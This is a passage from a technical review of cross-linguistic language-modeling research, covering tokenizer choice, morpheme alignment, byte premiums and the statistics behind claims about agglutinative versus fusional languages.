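BPE leaves four of the five words whole and splits the name Yuhanna ("John") in the middle. Morfessor finds every boundary except those in *öldürdü* ("killed"), which consists of *öl* ("die"), *dür* ("cause to") and *dü*, which marks the past tense. The rules split that word correctly but don't cover the name. Combining the rules with Morfessor gives the same split as human experts.

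### Which unit suits which language

The next table gives Park and colleagues' rank correlations between surprisal per verse and four statistics of the text before splitting. Values closer to zero mean that a model's difficulty depends less on how many word forms a language has or how long they are.

| | Characters | BPE | Morfessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
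| Moving-average type-token ratio | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Average word length | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

A language with longer words, such as Finnish, also tends to use fewer of them, so the low value for word length in character-level models is consistent with the earlier finding about text length.

Average surprisal was higher with characters than with either BPE or Morfessor, even though the low correlation in the character column makes characters look like the fairest unit. Switching to characters raised surprisal most for languages with few word forms, which partly explains why the results were more equal across languages.

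BPE beat characters in 49 of the 92 languages. Morfessor beat BPE in 66 and characters in 80. Characters beat Morfessor in the other twelve: Amharic, Central Aymara, Egyptian Arabic, Greenlandic, Hebrew, Mandarin Chinese, South Bolivian Quechua, Telugu, Xhosa, Yup'ik and the two varieties of Inuktitut. Park and colleagues point out that linguists have classified many of these as polysynthetic and suggest that Morfessor may not suit such languages.

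That cannot be the whole explanation. Amharic, Arabic and Hebrew often inflect inside the word, so splitting the word into consecutive pieces cannot isolate the root. In Mandarin, a written character usually stands for a whole morpheme, so a character model already uses the units that Morfessor is designed to find.

The most informative result comes from comparing a BPE model and a character model of the same Bible. For each Bible, Park and colleagues subtracted the character model's surprisal from the BPE model's and divided the difference by the average of the two. If BPE needs 110 bits per verse and characters need 100, the result is 10 / 105, or about 0.095. This relative difference had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the number of types (distinct words) in the Bible, so BPE tends to do worse relative to characters as the number of types grows.

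Comparing units of prediction on the same text avoids most of the problems of comparing languages, because the entropy of the text and differences in translators' style largely cancel out. When a BPE model of Greenlandic needs more bits than a character model of the same verses, the extra bits come from a shortcoming of the BPE model and can't be information in the language. At least part of the link between word forms and difficulty is therefore avoidable.

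Morfessor's advantage over BPE also grew with the number of types (0.86), as did the advantage of characters over Morfessor (0.71). Morfessor and BPE both beat characters in languages with few word forms. BPE falls behind as the number of forms rises, and Morfessor does too in languages with the richest morphology.

It is less clear that Morfessor does better because it finds morphemes. It also sets its own number of units, and some of the gain may come from having more examples of each. In a 2017 study that Park and colleagues summarize, Clara Vania and Adam Lopez found that BPE always did better than Morfessor across ten languages. Their models predicted whole words and used the smaller units only to represent the preceding words, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Knowledge of the grammar helped in both studies, and in Vania and Lopez's, hand-made analyses did far better than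 everything else.

In Park and colleagues' experiments, the rule-based methods also had the lowest surprisal in all seven languages where they were available: English, German, Finnish, Turkish, Indonesian, Plains Cree and Cuzco Quechua. These languages range from lightly to very heavily inflected, so correct boundaries seem to help in general. But seven languages are too few to tell whether correct boundaries help Turkish more than English, as they would have to for the gap between languages to narrow.

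### Vocabulary size in transformers

All these results come from LSTMs, most of them trained on less than a million words. *Apples to Apples?* evaluates GPT-2 models trained by Xiulin Yang, Catherine Arnett and Ethan Wilcox. These models provide a way to check whether the results also hold for transformers, because the largest tokenizer vocabulary for each language is ten times the size of the smallest.

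The total surprisal of a sentence correlated only weakly with the number of tokens, so even a tenfold change in vocabulary size seems to matter little here. If large vocabularies were as harmful as they seem to be on the Bibles, total surprisal should depend heavily on the tokenizer.

The amount of text probably explains much of the contrast. The Finnish models were trained on 12 million words, so even with the largest vocabulary, 81,920 units, each unit occurs at least 146 times on average. For a language with many word forms, a Bible might contain a few dozen examples of each. The comparison is limited because the correlation mixes differences between languages with differences between tokenizers, and the sample includes none of the polysynthetic languages on which BPE performed worst.

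Small transformers may still have difficulty with very large vocabularies for another reason. The smallest GPT-2 stores 768 numbers for each unit, or about 6 million for the smallest vocabulary and 63 million for the largest. Mayer Martins and colleagues warn that in models as small as theirs, these numbers can outnumber those in the rest of the network and distort the measured effect of vocabulary size.

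Most large systems use one tokenizer for many languages. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) compared 54 such tokenizers in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*. They trained a 1.27-billion-parameter transformer with each tokenizer on the same mixture of 31 languages, then measured the models' bits per byte on parallel sentences.

The language accounted for 99.4% of the variance in these scores, which leaves less than 1% for the tokenizer. But bits per byte depends mostly on how many bytes a script needs, so much of the 99.4% reflects writing systems. Meister and colleagues call bits per sentence arguably fairer for comparing languages. Comparisons within each language don't have this problem. In all 31 languages, changing the tokenizer altered the score more than retraining with a different random start did, and the scores of Chinese, Bengali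 and Korean varied most.

No tokenizer was best for every language, and 16 of the 54 came first in at least one. The tokenizer rankings for two languages had an average Kendall correlation of 0.42, which means that for a given pair of tokenizers, the same one was better in both languages about 71% of the time. The choice of tokenizer mattered more for languages with less training text. Every model trained on about the same number of tokens, so models whose tokenizers had longer units trained on more text. Part of a good tokenizer's advantage may come from this extra text.

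### How long a unit should be

With BPE, longer units mean a larger vocabulary, so the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of rarity. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) separated them with a transformer that reads and predicts bytes but groups them internally into longer segments. A new segment begins wherever the difficulty of predicting the next byte exceeds a threshold. By changing that threshold, they could set the average segment length anywhere from one to twelve bytes without enlarging the vocabulary.

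They compared models at equal computing cost. The number of operations needed for training is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × B / T

where N is the number of parameters, B is the number of bytes of training text and T is the average number of bytes per unit. Longer units mean fewer steps, and the savings can pay for a larger model or more text. For English, the best balance was about 60 bytes of text per parameter at any unit length. With a budget of 10²⁰ operations and units of 3.7 bytes, that allows roughly a billion parameters and 60 billion bytes of text. A model that works through the text one byte at a time can afford only about half as much of each.

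This is why character models do badly at equal compute. Limisiewicz and colleagues also trained 320 ordinary models on English with characters, BPE and a variant whose units can span several words. Character models needed 19% more bits than BPE models at 10¹⁹ operations, but only 6% more at 2 × 10²¹, the largest budget. At that budget, a BPE tokenizer with 90% of its vocabulary disabled did very slightly better than the full one. The best unit length for the segment-based models also fell, from 3.7 bytes at 10²⁰ operations to 3.3 at the largest budget.

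If the same holds in other languages, the large gaps between characters and BPE in small models should shrink with scale. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained segment-based models in five more languages, but only at 10²⁰ operations. They also included an artificial language, English text with a meaningless byte inserted between the real bytes, which doubles the text's length without changing its content.

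The table gives each language's byte premium, the number of bytes it needs for the content of one English byte. The last column is bits per byte multiplied by this premium, which gives the bits needed for the content of one English byte.

| Language | Byte premium | Best bytes per unit | Bits per byte | Bits per English byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.960 | 0.96 |
| French | 1.2 | 4.2 | 0.795 | 0.95 |
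| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 5.1 | 0.602 | 0.84 |
| Arabic | 1.6 | 4.6 | 0.564 | 0.90 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 5.7 | 0.461 | 0.92 |
| Padded English | 2.0 | 7.0 | 0.492 | 0.98 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 8.1 | 0.337 | 0.88 |

English needs almost three times as many bits per byte as Hindi, but the gap nearly disappears after adjusting for the byte premium. All the values in the last column lie between 0.84 and 0.98. Their order means little, because the test texts were not translations of one another and the English text came from a different collection. But the values are consistent with Limisiewicz and colleagues' conclusion that, with suitable units, models assign about the same probability to the same information in different languages.

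That warning doesn't apply to padded English, because its test text is the ordinary English text with bytes added. It needed about 2.5% more bits than the original, and because the extra bytes contain no information, the increase comes entirely from the wasteful encoding. Padding also raised the best amount of text from 62 bytes per parameter to 91, close to the 96 for Russian and Hindi. Russian's high ratio is therefore largely due to how computers store Cyrillic letters.

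Encoding doesn't fully explain the best unit size, though. Russian and padded English use the same number of bytes for the same content, but the best unit was 5.7 bytes for Russian and 7.0 for padded English, so the Russian unit held about a fifth less content. That would make sense if separating endings from stems helps the model, but the texts also differ, and one pair of languages isn't enough to confirm the explanation.

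Commonly used tokenizers are not close to these values. The tokenizers of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and EuroLLM, three families of multilingual models, split English and Arabic text into units longer than the best length, and Vietnamese and Hindi text into units that are too short.

### Whether a model can find its own units

The lack of stored words is less of a handicap for a byte-level model if the network can learn words from bytes. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer of about a billion parameters that predicts single bytes, testing it on copying strings of several English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the words, and the model kept attending to the same positions while it copied several letters in a row. It had apparently collected each word's information in one place.

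The prediction errors had a similar pattern. Many bytes had almost no loss, and the large losses came near the boundaries of these learned pieces. Most of the letters that make a text long therefore add few bits to the total loss, though each still requires a full step of computation.

Wang and colleagues found that byte models had lower loss than subword models with the same number of parameters, but higher loss when both used the same amount of computation. They had helped the byte models by adding a training phase that groups bytes in fours and extra stored numbers for short byte sequences. More computation seems to explain most of the byte models' advantage at equal parameter count, since running a subword model's layers four times closed most of the gap.

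In *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*, Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026) asked what units emerge in 18 languages when a model learns how to split words during training. One of their two methods, the subword segmental language model, adds up the probabilities of every possible way to split a word. Splits that make the text easier to predict gain weight during training. The researchers trained these models, each with only about two million parameters, on news text matched in size by byte premium.

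The model split words differently in agglutinative languages than in the rest. In English, it soon settled on "reap" and "ing" for "reaping", and its splits in Hindi also stabilized early. In Tamil, which is agglutinative, it split *vakuttu* correctly into *vaku* and *ttu* early in training but later switched to *va*, *kutt* and *u*. Its agreement with linguists' boundaries, on a scale from 0 to 1, ended at about 0.3 in Tamil, compared with 0.5 in English and 0.65 in Hindi. Vemula and Krishnamurthy conclude that, in agglutinative languages, departing from morpheme boundaries improved the model's predictions.

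Units were limited to five characters to keep the calculation manageable, which may have caused some of the mismatch between units and morphemes. The Hungarian stem *brigád* and the Indonesian stem *cerita* each have six letters, so the model could not keep either whole. It split them into *b* · *rigád* and *c* · *erita*, as one would expect if the limit forced the cut. The Tamil example doesn't have this problem, because all its morphemes fit within the limit. The other method, H-Net, has no such limit, and its units had almost no relation to morphemes in any of the 18 languages.

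To test whether the learned units are better, Vemula and Krishnamurthy split text into these units before training standard tokenizers on it, then trained small BERT models, which fill in missing units. Average perplexity fell from 9.8 to 3.8 in English, from 7.2 to 4.0 in Hindi and from 9.9 to 2.9 in Telugu. But this is perplexity per unit, and splitting text first produces more and shorter units. If it produced about 1.7 times as many in English, 1.4 times in Hindi and 2.1 times in Telugu, that alone would explain the drop.

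Scores on language tasks don't have this flaw, and on those tasks the learned units were competitive but not clearly better. Splitting the text with Morfessor before tokenizing it worked best overall. With a BPE tokenizer, this step raised accuracy in analyzing sentence structure from 66.3% to 69.2% in Telugu, an agglutinative language, but left it almost unchanged in English and Hindi. A tokenizer that, like Morfessor, chooses its pieces with a simple probability model reached 68.9% in Telugu without this step.

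## Unequal amounts of training text as the cause

A parallel corpus has the same content in every language. Developers usually measure other training collections in bytes or tokens, and the same number of bytes or tokens can hold much more content in one language than in another. A language may therefore look hard to predict only because its model had less content to learn from.

### How much content a megabyte holds

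A language with a byte premium of 3 needs three times as many bytes as English to express the same content. If a researcher trains one model on 10 MB of English and another on 10 MB of that language, the English model's training text contains three times as much content. Matching the content would take 30 MB of the other language.

*A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) calculated the premium for 1,155 languages from parallel texts. The values range from below 0.75 to above 5. Georgian has a premium of 4.34, so a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 MB of English.

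The number of bytes per character and the number of characters in the text determine the byte premium. Georgian letters and Chinese characters both take three bytes each, but a Chinese text uses far fewer characters than a Georgian text with the same content, which offsets much of their size.

The estimates are quite stable. Premiums from 100 lines of text per language pair had a correlation of 0.955 with those from the full collection. Compressing the files with gzip, a standard compression program, shrinks the premiums. A premium of 4.0 becomes about 1.7, so most of the extra bytes must be easy to predict, though they still count toward a data budget set in bytes.

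Arnett and colleagues also made a first check of whether byte premiums matter for performance. They predicted multilingual models' benchmark scores from each language's share of the training data, with and without correcting the shares for byte premiums. The corrected shares predicted the scores better, but the improvement was not significant (p = 0.13).

### A gap between agglutinative and fusional languages

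*Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) uses the byte premium to explain why models do worse on agglutinative languages such as Turkish than on fusional ones such as Spanish. Arnett and Bergen found this gap surprising because children learn regular, transparent endings early, which suggests that agglutinative languages should, if anything, be easier.

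To confirm that the gap exists, they tested whether adding a language's morphological type to a regression improved its fit in each of three sets of results.

| Models | What the regression predicts | Also taken into account | p-value for morphological type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerz and colleagues' models, 50 languages | perplexity | number of training tokens | 0.004 |
| Multilingual transformers, including BLOOM, XGLM and Llama 2 | scores on tasks such as commonsense reasoning | training data, language family, model and task | below 0.001 |
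| 1,989 small monolingual transformers, 252 languages | perplexity | model size and data size | below 0.001 |
| The same monolingual transformers | perplexity | model size, data size and language family | 0.02 |

The monolingual transformers came from a 2023 project led by Tyler Chang. They have between 4.6 and 29.5 million parameters and trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens. These fixed amounts of text make them the best controlled of the three sets, since the multilingual models had much more text in some languages than in others. European languages tend to be both fusional and rich in text, so the effects of morphological type and amount of training text are hard to separate in the multilingual models.

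Arnett and Bergen report the statistic for the last p-value in the table as χ²(3) = 3.33, which would correspond to p = 0.34. Comparing two linear regressions normally produces an F-value, and an F-value of 3.33 does give the reported p-value of 0.02, so the p-value is probably right and the statistic mislabeled.

These tests show that type helps predict the scores, but they don't show how large the gap is. Two of the three sets also rely on perplexity, which is difficult to compare across languages.

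### Tokens that cut across morphemes

The first explanation Arnett and Bergen tested was that tokenizers split agglutinative words in the wrong places. If a tokenizer splits a Turkish ending across two tokens, the model may not link it to the same ending in other words.

They built a measure called MorphScore, which uses lists of words with one marked morpheme boundary each, usually between the stem and what follows. A tokenizer gets 1 point if it splits the word at that boundary and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of other splits. Words it leaves whole don't count. For example, the Basque word *aldiz* consists of *aldi* and *z*, so *aldi · z* scores 1 and *al · diz* scores 0. A language's MorphScore is the average over its list of 112 to 2,000 words.

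The test covered 11 agglutinative and 11 fusional languages, each with its own tokenizer of up to 32,000 units. Tokenizers found the boundary in 66% of agglutinative words and 53% of fusional ones (p = 0.008), the reverse of what the explanation requires. The same test on the 22 listed scores gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the advantage for agglutinative languages is less certain than it looks, but there is no sign of a disadvantage. MorphScore also did not predict perplexity in the 15 languages with both measures (p = 0.58).

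In *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux object that one boundary per word is too few. The English word "gathered" has only one, but the Turkish *arabaları*, "the cars" as the object of a verb, has two. It consists of *araba* ("car"), *lar* (plural) and *ı* (object). The table compares MorphScore with F₁, a standard measure that uses every boundary. F₁ combines precision P, the share of the tokenizer's splits that are correct, with recall R, the share of true boundaries that it finds:

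F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

| Tokens | MorphScore | True boundaries found | Splits made | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gather · ed | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| gathere · d | 0 | 0 of 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| g · a · t · h · e · r · e · d | 1 | 1 of 1 | 7 | 0.25 |
| araba · lar · ı | 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| araba · ları | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| arabalar · ı | 0 | 1 of 2 | 1 | 0.67 |

(The paper prints 0.5 for the last two rows, but the formula gives 0.67.)

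MorphScore gives full marks to a tokenizer that splits "gathered" into single letters, because it does not penalize wrong splits. It also gives *araba · ları* full marks and *arabalar · ı* none, although each finds one of the word's two boundaries. It does not count boundaries between endings, which are more common in agglutinative languages. Poelman and colleagues add that missing one of these boundaries may do more harm than missing the one after the stem. Endings are short, so a token that takes one letter from the next ending may leave nothing recognizable.

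They then measured every boundary in 13 languages, using larger dictionaries of split words and a different set of tokenizers. In ten of the 13, tokenizers found a smaller share of the boundaries between endings than of those after the stem. In Hungarian, the shares were 44% and 71%. But agglutinative languages didn't have consistently better or worse F₁ scores than the others. Hungarian and Finnish are both agglutinative, but Hungarian had the highest score, 0.56, and Finnish had one of the lowest, 0.25. English scored 0.40. The better measure therefore doesn't support the idea that tokenizers fit agglutinative languages worse, but it also doesn't show that they fit them better, as the earlier measure did.

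*Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025) revises MorphScore in ways that address part of the criticism. The new version adds precision, which penalizes unnecessary splits, and allows up to three pieces per word: a prefix, a stem and a suffix. The paper compares the scores with the results of large multilingual models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 3, on seven tasks. Alignment explained at most 2.4% of the variance in performance, and better alignment correlated with slightly worse performance.

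The negative sign may be due to a shortage of training text in some languages. Llama 2's tokenizer had the highest recall of the five that Arnett and colleagues tested, which they attribute to it cutting words into very small pieces. A tokenizer does this most in languages for which it has few units, and the models probably had little training text in those languages too.

The revised measure still counts everything after the stem as one suffix. Its reference split for *arabaları* is *araba · ları*, so a tokenizer that correctly separates the plural from the object ending loses precision. *MoirfEolas and CríochScore* (2026), a study of tokenizers for Irish, also criticizes MorphScore for lacking boundaries between suffixes.

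### Inefficient use of the tokenizer vocabulary

A tokenizer that splits words in the right places can still be inefficient. It may use too many tokens for a given text, or fill its vocabulary with units that rarely occur. Arnett and Bergen measured both problems on the parallel sentences of FLORES-200, using tokenizers from the 2023 project.

The simpler measure is the number of tokens needed for the whole text. Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens than fusional ones (p = 0.014), but token count did not predict perplexity (p = 0.15).

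The other measure, Rényi efficiency, reflects how evenly the text uses the vocabulary. If pᵢ is the share of the text's tokens that are unit i, and V is the number of units, then

efficiency = log₂(Σ pᵢ^α) / ((1 − α) × log₂ V)

The constant α sets how strongly very frequent units affect the result, and Arnett and Bergen used the recommended value of 2.5. A tokenizer with four units that each make up a quarter of the text has an efficiency of 1. If the units instead make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the text, the efficiency is 0.73.

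Agglutinative languages averaged 0.547 and fusional ones 0.488 (p < 0.001). In a regression, Rényi efficiency explained 3% of the variance in perplexity and morphological type explained 10%. Arnett and Bergen concluded that inefficient tokenization could explain only a small part of the gap.

Poelman and colleagues dispute even this small part. Arnett and Bergen treat a high value as a defect, but the researchers who proposed the measure treat it as desirable, because using the units evenly gives each one some training. On that reading, the vocabularies of agglutinative languages are more efficient, so the explanation fails completely.

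The re-analysis also found that the original paper's scripts counted each language's measurement three times. This error made the sample look three times as large as it was and raised the t-statistic by a factor of √3. Correcting it raises the p-value for the number of tokens from 0.014 to about 0.16, so the 3.5% difference could easily be due to chance. The difference in Rényi efficiency remains significant, with a p-value of about 0.004.

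### Training on equal content

To test the third explanation, too little data, Arnett and Bergen needed models trained on the same amount of content in each language. They used the Goldfish models, which Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained for 350 languages (*Goldfish*, 2024). Each is a small GPT-2 transformer for a single language, with its own tokenizer of 50,000 units. The training sets are equivalent in content to 5 MB, 10 MB, 100 MB or 1 GB of English, where enough text exists. Khmer has a premium of 3.91, so its "10 MB" model trained on about 39 MB of Khmer.

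The amount of text makes an obvious difference at this scale. Given the prompt "Goldfish are", the English model trained on 5 MB of text gets stuck repeating "of the most", while the model trained on 1 GB continues with "a species of fish that are found in the sea".

Arnett and Bergen labeled 154 of the languages by morphological type. Agglutinative languages had an average perplexity of 143.6 and fusional ones 132.6, a difference that missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.077). They concluded that the gap goes away once training data are scaled by byte premium, and that no language is harder for a model because of its morphological type. They also found slightly higher byte premiums in agglutinative languages (p = 0.052), as one would expect if unequal data had caused the earlier gap.

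Arnett and Bergen's "perplexities" may be a better measure than the name suggests. Chang and colleagues score the Goldfish models by the total surprisal of the second half of each FLORES sentence, given the first half. For languages with only 5 or 10 MB of text, the average is about 130, close to Arnett and Bergen's figures. If Arnett and Bergen used the same scores, the tokenizer doesn't distort the comparison, and the models needed about 8% more bits for agglutinative languages. That difference is as large as one standard deviation among the Bibles in the study by Mielke and colleagues, so it would be hard to describe the gap as closed.

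### Why a p-value of 0.077 does not show equality

A p-value of 0.077 means that if the two types of language were equally hard, a difference at least this large would appear in about one of every 13 such studies. Poelman and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence for a gap and cannot be evidence that there is none. A small or noisy sample often gives a high p-value even when a real difference exists.

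If 0.077 is correct, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 23 points. The data are therefore compatible with no gap, but also with agglutinative languages scoring 17% worse.

The printed statistics are inconsistent here as well. The reported t-value of 1.180 corresponds to a p-value of 0.24, not the reported 0.077. A t-value of 1.780 would give exactly 0.077, so a digit in the t-value is probably wrong. If the p-value is wrong instead, the interval is even wider.

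Nor did Arnett and Bergen test whether the gap had become smaller. They had found a significant effect in one set of models and a non-significant one in another, but two such results can come from gaps of the same size. The appropriate test is on the change:

reduction = gap without scaling − gap with scaling

Their evidence for the earlier gap came from regressions, and their evidence against the later gap came from comparing averages, so they could not subtract one result from the other.

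Some of the remaining 11 points may not reflect morphology. Most languages scored between 110 and 140, but four scored above 300, three of them agglutinative. If those four had scored 130, the gap would be at least 3 points smaller. This favors Arnett and Bergen's conclusion, but it also shows that a few badly trained models can easily move such an average.

### What changed along with the data

Even if the gap had clearly disappeared, there would have been several possible causes, because the two sets of models differed in more than the amount of content. The table shows the conditions of the three tests, using the language counts that Poelman and colleagues corrected for missing values. Some languages count twice because they have two scripts.

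| | Morpheme boundaries | Tokenizer efficiency | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 22 | 53 | 149 |
| Agglutinative and fusional | 11 and 11 | 37 and 16 | 85 and 64 |
| Tokenizer vocabulary | up to 32,000 | up to 32,000 | 50,000 |
| Text for training the tokenizer | 10,000 lines | 10,000 lines | up to 100 MB |
| Parameters | 4.6 to 29.5 million | 4.6 to 29.5 million | 39 or 125 million |
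| Training text equalized by | tokens | tokens | content |

Only three languages appear in all three tests, so the results may also differ because the tests cover different languages. This problem is easier to fix than the others, because the tests of efficiency and data share 52 languages. Comparing the old and new models on those languages alone would at least hold the sample constant.

Another reason for doubt is that the earlier models were trained on equal numbers of tokens, not bytes, so a language that takes three bytes per letter did not automatically get a third of the content. The amount of content depended on how many tokens each language needs for the same text. Arnett and Bergen had measured this with the same tokenizers and found a difference of 3.5% between the two types. The agglutinative models therefore had about 3% less content on average than the fusional ones, at least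 in the languages of that test. Chang's team had varied the training data in tenfold steps, and a 3% shortfall should hardly be noticeable on that scale. Individual languages may have lost much more, but unequal content seems unable to explain an average gap in these models. If the gap really shrank in the Goldfish models, their larger networks and better-trained tokenizers are at least as plausible a reason.

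The case for the byte premium is stronger for the multilingual models, because their developers often report data in bytes. Correcting for the amount of text in bytes would overestimate how much content these models had seen in languages with high premiums, which need more bytes to express the same content.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Poelman and colleagues propose training two models for every language, with the same architecture, tokenizer and test text. One model would get 10 MB of training text, and the other would get 10 MB multiplied by the language's byte premium. The two amounts would be 10 and 43 MB for Georgian, while both would be 10 MB for English.

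Each pair shows how much the extra text helps that language, without any comparison of perplexities between languages. The gap between agglutinative and fusional languages can then be calculated twice, once with equal bytes of training text and once with equal content. Suppose that agglutinative languages need 10% more bits with equal bytes and 4% more with equal content. Scaling the amount of text would then account for six of the ten percentage points, and something else would account for the other four.

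No one appears to have published this experiment, or a direct reply to the critique. In the closest study, *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained tokenizers for 97 languages on 300 MB of text each, with and without scaling by byte premium. Scaling did not significantly change how many tokens the languages needed for FLORES (p = 0.54), but giving each language its own vocabulary size made the counts much more similar. So if scaling helps a language model, it probably does so through the model's own training text rather than through a more compact tokenizer. But Arnett and colleagues trained no language models, and say their results allow no conclusions about performance.

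The Goldfish models already include something close to the proposed pairs. Russian has a byte premium of about 2, so its "5 MB" model trained on about 10 MB of Russian and its "10 MB" model on about 20 MB. These are the two amounts the experiment calls for, and both models have 39 million parameters. Their tokenizers differ because each was trained on its own model's text, but the models could still be compared by total surprisal on FLORES. The same comparison would work for any other language with a premium near 2. For the rest, one could estimate the missing scores from those of the existing models.

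### Differences that remain with equal content

No one has yet made that comparison, so the best evidence about equal content comes from parallel corpora. Mielke and colleagues found clear differences in difficulty between languages on both Europarl and the Bibles. Byte premiums cannot have caused these differences, because every language had the same content.

Byte premiums also explain little about the languages that started the debate. The Finnish and Hungarian versions of the speeches are only slightly longer than the English one, and most of their letters take one byte. Their premiums are therefore only a little above 1, so scaling by them would barely change the size of the training sets. The correction is large for languages such as Georgian, Khmer and Burmese, mainly because of their scripts.

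Shani and colleagues nevertheless cite Arnett and Bergen for the claims that morphology is a much weaker predictor of performance once researchers control for tokenization or the amount of content, and that the effect of lexical diversity weakens when training data are equalized by byte premium. But Arnett and Bergen never measured lexical diversity. The strong correlation between the number of distinct words and difficulty came from Bibles with the same verses in every language, so equal content did not remove it.

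## How far correlations over a few dozen languages can be trusted

Much of the evidence for and against each proposed cause consists of correlations across 21 European languages or a few dozen languages with Bible translations. With samples this small, chance can produce a correlation or hide one, and researchers who try enough measures will probably find one that seems to predict difficulty.

### Other measures of grammar

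Besides counting inflectional categories, Mielke and colleagues tested several other properties of grammar. One of these, head-POS entropy, measures how hard it is to predict the part of speech (POS) of a word's head, the word it depends on, from the word itself. In "the old house", "the" depends on "house". "The" nearly always depends on a noun, so its entropy is close to 0. If "only" depended on a verb half the time and on a noun the other half, its entropy would be 1 bit. The average over three occurrences of "the" and one of "only" would be about 0.25 bits.

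On Europarl, the average had practically no correlation with difficulty, although a low average means that words reveal a lot about their grammatical surroundings, which might help a model. The skewness of the values, which reflects how far a few very uncertain words stretch the distribution, had only a slightly stronger correlation, at 0.032 for BPE models and 0.158 for character models.

Dependency length is the distance between a word and its head, such as the five words from "flights" to "were" in the sentence about canceled flights. Languages with longer dependencies might be harder for an LSTM to predict. Dependency length had much higher Pearson correlations with difficulty, at 0.486 for BPE models and 0.522 for character models.

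The last two measures came from the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database in which linguists have classified more than 2,000 languages by nearly 200 features. It has many gaps, and only about half of the 62 Bible languages had an entry for either feature. The table shows the average difficulty coefficient d for each category.

| Category | Languages | d, BPE | d, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
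| Few prefixes or suffixes | 5 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Strongly suffixing | 22 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Weakly suffixing | 2 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Strongly prefixing | 1 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Subject, object, verb | 7 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Subject, verb, object | 18 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Verb, subject, object | 5 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Verb, object, subject | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| No dominant order | 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Neither feature made a significant difference. With BPE, the only strongly prefixing language needed about 13% more bits than the average strongly suffixing one, but we can't tell from a single language whether its prefixes are the reason.

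Park and colleagues had better data for the same kind of test. They filled gaps in the atlas with data from reference grammars, used all twelve of its morphological features, and compared only categories with at least five languages. No feature was significantly associated with surprisal in character models, but six were in BPE models and four in models using Morfessor's units. The table gives the share of variance in surprisal that each of these features explains.

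| Feature | BPE | Morfessor | Languages with lower surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much one case ending expresses | 28% | 11% | those without case |
| Marking of subjects and objects | 28% | 14% | those without marking |
| Marking in possessive phrases | 23% | not significant | those that mark one noun or neither |
| Marking in the language as a whole | 25% | not significant | those with single or no marking |
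| Whether subject and object can both go unmarked | 6% | not significant | those where they can |
| Whether verb forms for different persons coincide | 20% | 7% | those where they do, or with no such forms |
| Prefixes or suffixes | not significant | 6% | strongly prefixing ones |

The Turkish phrase *evin kapısı* ("the door of the house"), for example, has an ending on both nouns. Languages with this kind of double marking had higher surprisal than the rest.

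Languages with less inflection generally had lower surprisal, which supports the view that morphology matters for BPE models. But the six results are not independent evidence, because four of them concern where a language puts its grammatical marking, and one of those four combines two others. How tightly endings attach to words and how many categories a verb expresses, two features that Gerz and colleagues had used to classify languages, showed no association with surprisal.

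### Correcting for 28 tests

If a measure has no connection with difficulty, a test of it still gives a p-value below 0.05 one time in twenty. Among 28 independent tests of useless measures, at least one would do so 76% of the time. Both groups of researchers therefore used a correction that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit:

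limit for rank k = 0.05 × k / number of tests

The largest p-value below its limit counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. This keeps the expected share of false findings among the significant results to at most 5%. The table shows the procedure for the nine smallest p-values that Mielke and colleagues report for these tests.

| Rank | Measure, texts and units | Correlation | p-value | Limit |
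|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distinct words, Bibles, BPE | Spearman | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0018 |
| 2 | Distinct words, Bibles, BPE | Pearson | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0036 |
| 3 | Length in characters, Bibles, characters | Pearson | 0.000013 | 0.0054 |
| 4 | Length in characters, Bibles, characters | Spearman | 0.00048 | 0.0071 |
| 5 | Length in characters, Europarl, characters | Pearson | 0.0026 | 0.0089 |
| 6 | Length in characters, Europarl, characters | Spearman | 0.0083 | 0.0107 |
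| 7 | Dependency length, Europarl, characters | Pearson | 0.015 | 0.0125 |
| 8 | Length in characters, Europarl, BPE | Pearson | 0.0185 | 0.0143 |
| 9 | Dependency length, Europarl, BPE | Pearson | 0.032 | 0.0161 |

Dependency length's p-value of 0.015 just misses its limit, though it would have counted as significant if the researchers had tested nothing else. (They used the fifth limit as their cutoff although six results qualify, but this doesn't change which results count as significant.) Dependency length may still matter, because the correction shows only that a result this strong is unremarkable among so many tests.

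### How one language can carry a correlation

A better reason to doubt the result for dependency length is that, for character models, Pearson's coefficient was 0.522 but Spearman's was only 0.092. A gap like this is typical when one or two extreme languages produce most of the correlation.

Suppose that 20 languages show no relationship at all between two measures, and that a twenty-first is k standard deviations above their average on both. Pearson's correlation across all 21 languages is then

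r = k² / (21 + k²)

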